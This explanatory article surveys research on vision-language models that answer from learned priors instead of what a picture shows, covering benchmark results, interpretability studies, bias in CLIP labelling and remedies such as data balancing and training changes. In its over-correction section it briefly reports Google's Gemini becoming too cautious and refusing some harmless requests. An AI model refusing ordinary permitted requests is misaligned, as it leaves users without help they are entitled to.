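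The table gives accuracy on altered images and how it changed with two kinds of help. The close-up column shows the result for the crop or the enlarged view, whichever worked better for that model. In the paired test, the model received the ordinary and altered images together and had to compare them.

| Model | Altered image alone | With better close-up | With ordinary image alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
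| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +4.5 | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +11.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6% | −1.4 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 40.3% | −2.2 | +9.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 27.5% | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 37.5% | −5.7 | +4.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.7% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.5% | −0.7 | +11.4 |

Close-up crops helped the two closed models but reduced the accuracy of five of the six open ones. The results for boxes are incomplete because several open models weren't tested with them on fashion logos and common objects. With crops, InternVL3.5 38B gave the usual answer slightly less often, but its unclear or off-target answers increased by 8.5 points and its accuracy did not improve.

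The effect also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points. Enlarged views raised it by 5.3 points on brain scans, where the models had to detect that the tumour area came from a different type of scan. Poor visibility may explain some of those errors. On counting tasks, even enlarged views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and raised the bias rate by 1 point.

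These results seem to conflict with the VLMBias experiment, in which cropping the image to the relevant part more than doubled accuracy. The prompts may explain the difference, because VLMBias used neutral questions, while the main PriVE-Bench prompts mentioned the usual fact, such as that camels have humps, before asking about the picture. Cropping can remove visual cues to the usual answer, but it leaves the reminder in the prompt.

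PriVE-Bench also includes failures unrelated to unusual details. The eight models correctly answered only 61% to 84% of the questions about ordinary images, so some of them would probably have failed on the altered images even without a misleading prior.

### Looking for the detail inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal states contain the detail its answer leaves out. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten open models, using pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana.

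In most models, the internal states for a blue banana differed from those for an ordinary yellow one by about as much when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue". Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that the models still represented the colour when they gave the wrong answer.

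The team also measured how far the true colour scored above the usual one in each model's last layer. Across the models, this lead had a correlation of 0.847 with accuracy, compared with 0.198 for the strength of the colour signal in earlier layers. The low correlation is more informative than the high one, which is to be expected because the last layer's scores largely determine the answer.

In a further test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced internal states from the blue-banana run with those from the yellow-banana run. This changed between 60% and 84% of the outputs from the true colour to the usual one. Replacing only the states of image tokens often had the full effect, while replacing only those of text tokens almost never changed the answer. So at that point in the calculation, the colour was still stored mainly in the image tokens. Both runs used the same question, so the experiment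 doesn't rule out that text has an influence.

A colour covers most of the object and is easy to represent, so the finding may not extend to an extra fifth leg, which takes up far fewer patches and which the model has to tell apart from the legs next to it.

### Does the pull come from the text or the picture?

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" made no difference in *CounterCount*, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer. However, a change of wording had a large effect in *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026). Alam showed 14 models pictures of finished board games and asked who had won or lost. The boards stayed the same, but the prompt stated either the standard rule or its reverse, for example that the player with fewer pieces wins.

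| Wording of the outcome | Standard rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Meaningless tags, such as "KAP" and "POM" | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| The same tags, defined as good and bad outcomes | 66.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the models had almost no success with the reversed rule until the prompt avoided the idea of winning. Alam calls this "semantic fixation", in which a model keeps to the familiar meaning of a situation after the prompt has changed it. The gap also appeared when the models received the board as text (69.2% and 58.6%), so it doesn't depend on vision. But the models also had trouble reading the boards. Accuracy was only about 70% even when the question simply asked who had more or fewer pieces, or who had completed a line.

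Alam then tried a similar change of wording on the counting pictures in VLMBias. Asking for the number of "ITEMs", with one ITEM defined as one visible leg, raised average accuracy from 11.6% to 15.0%. Turning the picture upside down instead raised it to 13.3%. Doing both raised it to 20.7%, and all 14 models improved.

The two experiments changed different things, so this result need not contradict the null result for generic names. *CounterCount* replaced a specific name with a generic one, while Alam's original question already used the generic word "animal". Alam's new version told the model to count what was visible and gave it an unfamiliar unit to count. That makes it closer to the warning in *CounterCount*, which had a similar effect. Naming the species seems to add little when the picture already shows it, but a question about "the legs of this animal" can still prompt the model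 to recall a fact instead of counting.

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how text influences what models say about a picture. They asked small open models to complete captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They counted a case as biased if the model gave the same wrong word with and without the picture. The team then asked the models whether the picture showed soccer, who was playing which sport, and whether the women were playing volleyball.

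In biased cases, four models recognised the right activity 64% to 93% of the time and the right pairings 74% to 89% of the time. They rejected false pairings only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% in unbiased cases. Part of the problem may be a tendency to answer "yes", which was correct for the questions about right activities and pairings but wrong for those about false pairings. *CounterCount* avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason. But a tendency to answer "yes" should also have raised the biased cases' scores on the first two kinds of question, and those scores were about 10 points lower than in unbiased cases.

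When a model answered all of these questions correctly, it usually completed the caption correctly too. Accuracy was 90% to 96% when the text alone almost completely favoured the wrong word, and 93% to 98% when the text favoured it less strongly. Fang and colleagues also found captions where a small rewording corrected the answer, but they selected these examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples don't measure how common it is.

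Nooralahzadeh and colleagues place the failure later, after the model has represented the colour. This difference may come from the tasks, since a picture of a blue banana contains no yellow banana to rule out, whereas the beach picture does contain volleyball. This could also explain why directing more attention to an image sometimes fails to help, since the model may also attend more to the misleading object.

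A formula in Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, helps to reconcile reports that text dominates with reports that images do. The team gave four small open models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They predicted each model's preference as follows:

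preference = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior preference

All the quantities except the weights are log odds, and positive values favour the text's answer. The prior preference is the model's preference given only the question. Suppose the prior preference is zero, the passage supplies evidence of +6 for "grey", and the picture supplies −4, which favours "blue". With a text weight of 0.8 and an image weight of 1.1, the total is 4.8 − 4.4 = +0.4. The model answers "grey" even though it gives more weight to the image, because the passage is clearer evidence.

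Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where they degraded at most one source, by blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. The formula then predicted the models' preferences well when both were degraded, with an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 for three models and 0.69 for Gemma 3. A rule that always followed the stronger source did worse, which suggests that the models combine the two sources.

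"Text" means a contradictory passage in the study by Barua and colleagues, the wording of a rule or question in Alam's, and the rest of a caption in the one by Fang and colleagues. None of these is the same as the knowledge that birds have two legs, which a model can recall even when the prompt doesn't mention birds.

A picture can also support both answers. An image of a three-legged peacock shows three legs, but it also shows a bird, and birds usually have two. The picture triggers the expectation of two legs, even if the model learned that fact mostly from text. This would explain why blocking the "peacock" tokens helps and why changing the name in the question doesn't.

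### Which explanation fits which task?

For colour and for the shape of signs, the evidence suggests that models detect the unusual detail but answer from their prior instead. Qwen3-VL 32B named the colours and shapes of plain figures correctly every time, so its errors on recoloured animals and reshaped signs don't come from an inability to recognise colours and shapes.

When counts are small, the results mostly suggest that larger models see the unusual detail and ignore it. Qwen3-VL 32B counted circles correctly 93.8% of the time when there were eight or fewer, but it counted the legs correctly on only 4.2% of the altered animals. Some of the difference is because legs overlap and circles don't, but worked examples wouldn't have helped so much if the model had been unable to detect the legs.

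Weak counting matters more when the numbers are larger. On the edited pictures in *CounterCount*, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary pictures, accuracy didn't decline steadily as the number rose, presumably because a model can recall that a spider has eight legs without counting them.

The strength of the prior also varies with the subject of the picture. Models gave the usual number for 73% of the edited pictures of insects and other crawling animals, compared with 9% for houses and other buildings. This may be because nearly every ant has six legs, while the number of chimneys varies from one cottage to another.

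When a part is missing, it is hardest to tell whether a model failed to see the change or saw it and ignored it. Models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when something had been removed, and 22% to 36% of the time when something had been added. A model can detect an extra leg directly, but to notice a missing one it has to check the place where the leg should be. The models may never have checked, in which case there was no visual evidence for the prior to override.

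## Do larger models, more data or special training remove the problem?

No remedy tested so far removes the problem completely. More training data helps models with rare things and distant places, but it can leave stereotypes unchanged or make them worse. Larger models score higher on average but do not reliably cope better with misleading backgrounds. Training that targets a specific failure has sometimes greatly reduced it, but researchers have tried these methods mostly on small models.

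### More data and offensive labels

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 public CLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the English part of LAION-2B. The test pictures came from the Chicago Face Dataset, which shows 597 people, who chose their own race and gender labels, in the same grey T-shirt with neutral expressions. For each face, a model had to pick the best of eight captions: "a photo of a human being", or the same phrase with "human being" replaced by "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". These seven replacement terms came from OpenAI's bias test of the original CLIP.

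The table shows how often two of the models chose "criminal". The smaller has about 150 million parameters and the larger about 430 million.

| Group | Smaller model, 400M | Smaller model, 2B | Larger model, 400M | Larger model, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
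| Black women | 44% | 33% | 21% | 41% |
| Latina women | 21% | 14% | 4% | 39% |
| White women | 13% | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Asian women | 7% | 2% | 0% | 7% |

With more data, the smaller model used the label less for every group except White women, while the larger one used it more for all eight groups. The paper's headline increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men are in percentage points.

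For most men, the larger model mainly replaced one offensive label with another. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by 63 points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65. Asian men were an exception, as the share labelled "human being" rose by 50 points. With more data, the share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. The animal labels stayed close to zero in every model.

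These percentages don't predict how often a product would call someone a criminal. Seven of the eight captions were offensive, and reporting bias put the only harmless one, "a photo of a human being", at a disadvantage because people rarely caption portraits that way. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels or wording could reverse the results. The comparison for larger models also uses only one architecture, and the bigger collection differs in more than size because LAION accepted looser matches between picture and caption. The difference between groups is harder to attribute to the test's design, since everyone wore the same clothes and was tested with the same eight captions. Black men received the "criminal" label more often than White men in all four columns, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

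Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Scaling for Fairness?*, ran a similar test with two other collections of faces, FairFace and PATA. They measured how unequally a model uses a label such as "criminal" for two groups:

skew = (higher rate ÷ lower rate) − 1

If a model labels 4% of one group and 1% of another as criminals, the skew is 3. The table gives the largest skew between any two racial groups for models trained on the two LAION sets.

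| Model | Faces | 400M | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | FairFace | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Smaller | PATA | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Larger | FairFace | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| Larger | PATA | 5.3 | 14.4 |

More data reduced the skew in only one of the four cases. However, the larger model labelled about 3% of FairFace faces as criminals with either dataset, so the steep rise in the first study didn't recur. The label list here also included ordinary words for gender and race, which probably gave the models a harmless alternative. The skew is also unstable when rates are low. If a model labels 3% of one group and 0.2% of another, the skew is 14, but one more face per thousand in the second group would reduce it to 9.

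Al Sahili and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's CLIP with a multilingual text encoder. With English labels, the original larger model classified 13% of FairFace faces as criminals, and two multilingual versions classified 22% and 27%. These versions replaced the text encoder but didn't add pictures from more countries, so the result is weak evidence against collecting more varied images.

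More varied images help models recognise where a photograph was taken. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared training on 100 billion different image-text pairs with training on 10 billion pairs ten times over, which took the same amount of computing. The larger collection raised one model's accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs from 35.9% to 41.7%. It also reduced differences in error rates between groups, but did not change the model's general preference for one gender or its association of gender with occupation.

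A larger sample of the web may contain enough Telugu captions for a model to learn from, but the share of women among the nurses pictured stays about the same. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that training CLIP for longer on unbalanced data strengthened its links between gender and occupation.

### Larger models and misleading backgrounds

Because average accuracy can hide failures on rare cases, researchers often report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test pictures into groups, calculate the accuracy for each group and keep the lowest figure:

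worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups of (correct answers in the group ÷ pictures in the group)

Suppose a model has to tell city cars from country vehicles in 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| City cars in a city | 450 | 96% |
| City cars in the countryside | 50 | 40% |
| Country vehicles in the countryside | 450 | 96% |
| Country vehicles in a city | 50 | 60% |

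The model classifies 914 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, an overall accuracy of 91.4%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, which shows that it relies heavily on the background.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public matching models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. It measured overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, a model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue because the collection has few blond men. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, because its makers pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

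The table shows rank correlations across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicts overall accuracy well but is almost useless for predicting how a model copes with two misleading cues. Overall accuracy is not a much better predictor. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

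Larger models often also have newer training data, so the team made 26 further comparisons in which only size changed. On average, the larger versions gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. UrbanCars scores rose in 12 cases and fell in 13, and in one series of SigLIP-2 models they went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as size increased. With another set of prompts, the correlation between size and UrbanCars results was 0.19 instead of 0.05. These results are better evidence that size doesn't reliably help with these cues than that it does harm.

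Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the added object both suited the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Dividing pictures into smaller patches helped more consistently. Models with 16-pixel patches beat otherwise matched models with 32-pixel patches in six of seven UrbanCars comparisons, with an average gain of 6.8 points across all seven.

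The paper also credits curated training data with improvements of up to 25%. That figure is the approximate gap, in percentage points, on UrbanCars between models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered and enhanced collection (78.7%), and those trained on the similarly large CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%). The two collections trained different kinds of model, so curation may not explain the whole gap. Models trained on other curated sets did much worse on UrbanCars. Those trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B averaged 49.7%, and those trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of a billion pairs, averaged 62.0%, the same as models trained on an unfiltered collection of that size. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models scored 81.1% and the models trained on unfiltered data 52.7%. Filtering seems to have helped on CelebA, which has one misleading cue, but not on UrbanCars, which has two.

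These were all matching models. For multimodal large language models, *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average results from three tests with pictures that defy common sense, such as a chair floating in mid-air. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 66.8% and the 32-billion-parameter version 71.3%, while the share of prior answers fell only from 31.5% to 27.3%. Commercial models' scores on VLMBias rose much more steeply, but it's unclear how much scale contributed, because developers changed the training data and methods at the same time and haven't disclosed how.

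### Balancing the data

If a bigger sample keeps the same imbalance, developers can change the proportions instead. The balancing method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gives each training example a weight, q, which determines its chance of staying in the dataset. For gender and nursing, the weights have to satisfy this condition:

sum over all pictures of q × (g − 0.5) × n = 0

Here g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and n is 1 if the picture shows a nurse and 0 otherwise. With 70 female and 30 male nurses, the condition holds if each man has a weight of 1 and each woman has a weight of 3/7, which leaves about 30 of each. A similar condition balances men and women over the whole dataset. The algorithm searches for weights that satisfy all such conditions while changing the data as little as possible. In practice it removed about 10% of the examples.

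In the team's best experiment, on 10 billion filtered training examples, the SigLIP model had to choose whether a man or a woman had a given occupation. The bias score was the gap between how often it chose each gender, for the occupation where that gap was largest. Balancing reduced the score on FairFace from 38.8 to 29.9 points, which means the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of about 69%. On MIAP, which has more everyday scenes, the score fell from 28.4 to 20.5 points.

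Whether balancing harmed performance depended on the rest of the training. With lightly filtered data, balancing improved image classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. The team traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people, which are rare in ImageNet but common in caption tests. With better-filtered data and the newer SigLIP design, balancing did not reduce performance, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. The balanced models could also tell men from women as well as before, which they need to do to match pictures with captions containing words such as "mother" and "father".

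Languages can also be balanced by repeating rare examples instead of removing common ones. Wang and colleagues raised the shares of seven languages, including Bengali, Maori and Swahili, from between 0.001% and 0.267% of their data to 1% each. Results improved for these languages and on tests of cultural diversity, with little effect on widely used languages. Filtering by CLIP score lowered results on the diversity tests, and the loss didn't disappear at larger scale.

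### Why balance can leave a bias in place

Even after a dataset is balanced, a bias can persist through proxies, which are related things in the picture, such as the cockpits in the earlier example of pilots. Suppose a dataset has pictures of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 100 of each are nurses. Children appear in 30 of the 100 pictures of female nurses and 30 of the 100 pictures of male nurses. Among the people who aren't nurses, children appear in 180 of the 900 pictures of women and 45 of the 900 pictures of men.

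Overall, 60 of the 285 pictures with children show nurses (21%), compared with 140 of the 1,715 without children (8%). A model that relies on this cue would therefore give "nurse" a higher probability whenever a child is present. Because women appear with children more often, the model's average probability of "nurse" would be 10.9% for women and 9.1% for men. The true figure is 10% for both, so checking the share of women among the nurses would not reveal this bias.

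Balancing every possible proxy isn't practical, because a developer has to list them all in advance. Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. The 2023 paper from which Sarridis and colleagues took UrbanCars calls this a "whac-a-mole dilemma".

### Over-correction

A correction can also go too far. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian and depicted America's founders with a similar mix. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It also acknowledged the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

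A varied set of pictures is a reasonable answer to a request for "a nurse", which leaves gender and race open, but not to a request for US senators in 1850, who were all white men. A system that aims for the same variety whatever the prompt specifies has replaced one prior with another, and the new one can override evidence as the old one did. Balanced training data carries less of this risk than a rule applied to every request, because a model can still learn from other captions what senators looked like in 1850. Even in training, the right proportions depend on the purpose, and no algorithm can choose them.

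Corrections inside a model have a similar limit. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) adjusts internal units it calls social neurons, using a setting that controls how strongly they are changed. The CLIP columns below show the results of adjusting CLIP's text side. LLaVA's general score comes from MME, a broad test of multimodal skills. Lower bias scores are better.

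| Strength | CLIP accuracy | CLIP bias | LLaVA general score | LLaVA bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 16.7 | 1,440 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 99.1% | 8.7 | 1,496 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 98.5% | 7.1 | 1,454 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 96.3% | 9.2 | 1,360 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 13.2 | 1,152 | 0.41 |

A moderate correction more than halved CLIP's bias score with almost no loss of performance. At full strength, CLIP lost accuracy and its bias rose again, while LLaVA's bias kept falling but its general score dropped by a fifth. Applying the full-strength correction to CLIP's image side instead reduced accuracy to 59.1%.

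### Synthetic and counterfactual images

Developers can also make pictures that the web lacks. An image generator could produce the same operating theatre once with a male surgeon and once with a female surgeon, or the same dog once with four legs and once with five. Because each pair differs only in the detail that matters, a model can't use the surroundings to find the right answer.

Synthetic pictures have helped with narrow skills such as reading clocks, but their benefit for social bias is less clear. Chen and colleagues got mixed results, but their generated pictures illustrated existing captions and weren't designed to balance the data.

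Checking the new pictures takes the most work, because image generators share many of the priors that the pictures are meant to correct. A picture that does not match its label teaches the model the error the developer wanted to remove. *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites the labour involved and the reliance on AI-generated content as reasons to change the training method instead.

### Rewarding use of the image

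Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the model guessed it without using the picture. CFPO, short for Counterfactual Policy Optimization, adds a reward for depending on the image:

training score = reward for correct answers + γ × (difference between the model's predictions with and without the key visual details)

To calculate the difference, the method finds the image tokens whose attention from the words of the question is at least two standard deviations above the average. It replaces their content with an average of all the image tokens and runs the model again. If the probability of "three" falls from 60% to 10%, the answer depended on those tokens. If it falls only to 58%, the model was probably relying on something else. The setting γ controls how much the difference counts.

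The added term rewards any dependence on the image, even on the wrong detail, so the reward for correct answers still has to guide the model towards the right one. Giving the added term too much weight can also do damage. In one version of the method, doubling this weight, γ, lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 56.4%, and the model's answers became less varied late in training.

Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with two standard reinforcement learning methods, with and without CFPO. CFPO raised average accuracy over ten tests from 53.9% to 55.3% with one method and from 55.6% to 58.5% with the other. The paper's figures of 3.17% and 6.25% are relative gains. The best alternative, an earlier technique that hides random parts of the picture, reached 54.6% and 57.2%, about one point less than CFPO. With CFPO, each training step took roughly 50% longer and needed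 about 10 gigabytes more memory, though the team expects better software to reduce the extra time.

The improvement was larger in mathematics and logic (4.3 points with the second method) than on everyday images (1.5 points). With that method, accuracy hardly changed on POPE, which checks whether models report objects that aren't there. None of the ten tests measures a bias rate on counterfactual images, so the results don't show how CFPO would affect a model's answer about a three-legged bird. One example suggests that CFPO may help with such images. The models were shown a six-colour pride flag and asked how many colours would remain without yellow. The model without CFPO based its answer on a seven-colour rainbow and answered six, while the one with CFPO listed the flag's six colours and answered five.

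### Correcting the language model with text

TACT, a method by Ling and colleagues, is based on the view that the multimodal model has already detected the unusual detail but its language model overrides it. TACT therefore trains only the language model and uses no pictures.

The team collected common facts, such as that strawberries are red, and asked Qwen3-VL 8B about each one 30 times without an image. If at least 24 answers gave the usual value, they replaced it with a rare one. Another model then described a scene in which the rare value was true, and this description replaced the image in a question. The team kept only questions that Qwen3-VL 8B got wrong at first. Where repeated attempts produced both right and wrong answers, they trained the model on the correct reasoning and then taught it to prefer that to the incorrect reasoning. Where every attempt failed, a much larger Qwen model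 supplied the reasoning.

On real pictures, average accuracy rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, nine points above the untreated 32-billion-parameter model. The share of prior answers fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. Scores on three general tests changed by no more than 0.3 points.

Three of the four sets of questions had only two possible answers, so fewer prior answers and higher accuracy are the same result there. The model apparently didn't learn to pick the unusual answer without checking the picture, even though that answer was correct in every training question. Its accuracy on ordinary versions of the test pictures barely changed, going from 94.2% to 94.0% on one test and from 91.6% to 91.9% on another.

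It is less certain how far the improvement extends. The team removed from the training data objects that appear in the tests, but did not remove the types of surprise found in the tests. For example, the training set has a category for prey that overpowers its predator, and the largest gain, 17 points, was on a test with pictures such as a rabbit dragging a tiger. The experiment shows that what a model learns from text can carry over to pictures, but not that it carries over to types of surprise missing from the training data. It also covers only one model.

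### Instructions at the time of use

Users who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Ling and colleagues tested the untreated Qwen3-VL 8B on 285 multiple-choice questions about unusual pictures, and it got 132 wrong. They then repeated those 132 questions, asking the model to describe the relevant detail before answering, and it got 35 right. They didn't repeat the questions it had first got right, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown. If the instruction spoiled none of those answers, accuracy would rise by about 12 points, nearly as much as TACT raised it on the same kind of question.

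The remaining errors show that this approach can fail when a model generates a false description that supports the usual answer. For example, Qwen3-VL's output described the floating chair as "resting on its legs atop the patterned rug".

More general instructions had small or unpredictable effects on VLMBias, CounterCount and MultiBBQ. Worked examples and image tools can help more, but the user has to supply suitable examples, and the model has to call the tools itself.

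### Widen the data or change how models learn?

Researchers disagree about which approach deserves more effort. Wang and colleagues argue that very large, lightly filtered collections are vital for inclusive models. A model can't recognise a Telugu caption or a particular kind of stove if its training data included no examples, and no change to the training objective can supply the missing information. Al Sahili and colleagues also prioritise data, but want developers to choose it for balance as well as size.

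The main objection to adding more data is that each further gain in accuracy takes many more examples than the last. Photographs of five-legged dogs will also always be scarce, and more data from the same web will contain the same stereotypes.

Researchers who want to change how models learn argue that a model should follow the picture even when nothing like it appeared in training. Yu and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer, while Ling and colleagues blame how the language model weighs visual evidence against expectation. Both groups improved their models without collecting new photographs, but so far one method has brought modest gains on general tests and the other large gains on surprising cases similar to those used in its training. Neither method can help when the encoder fails to detect the relevant detail.

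The two approaches also overlap. TACT changes how the language model treats evidence and leaves the image-processing parts alone, but it does so with thousands of new examples, which deliberately widen the data. Balancing uses the standard training objective but changes how much a shortcut helps the model.
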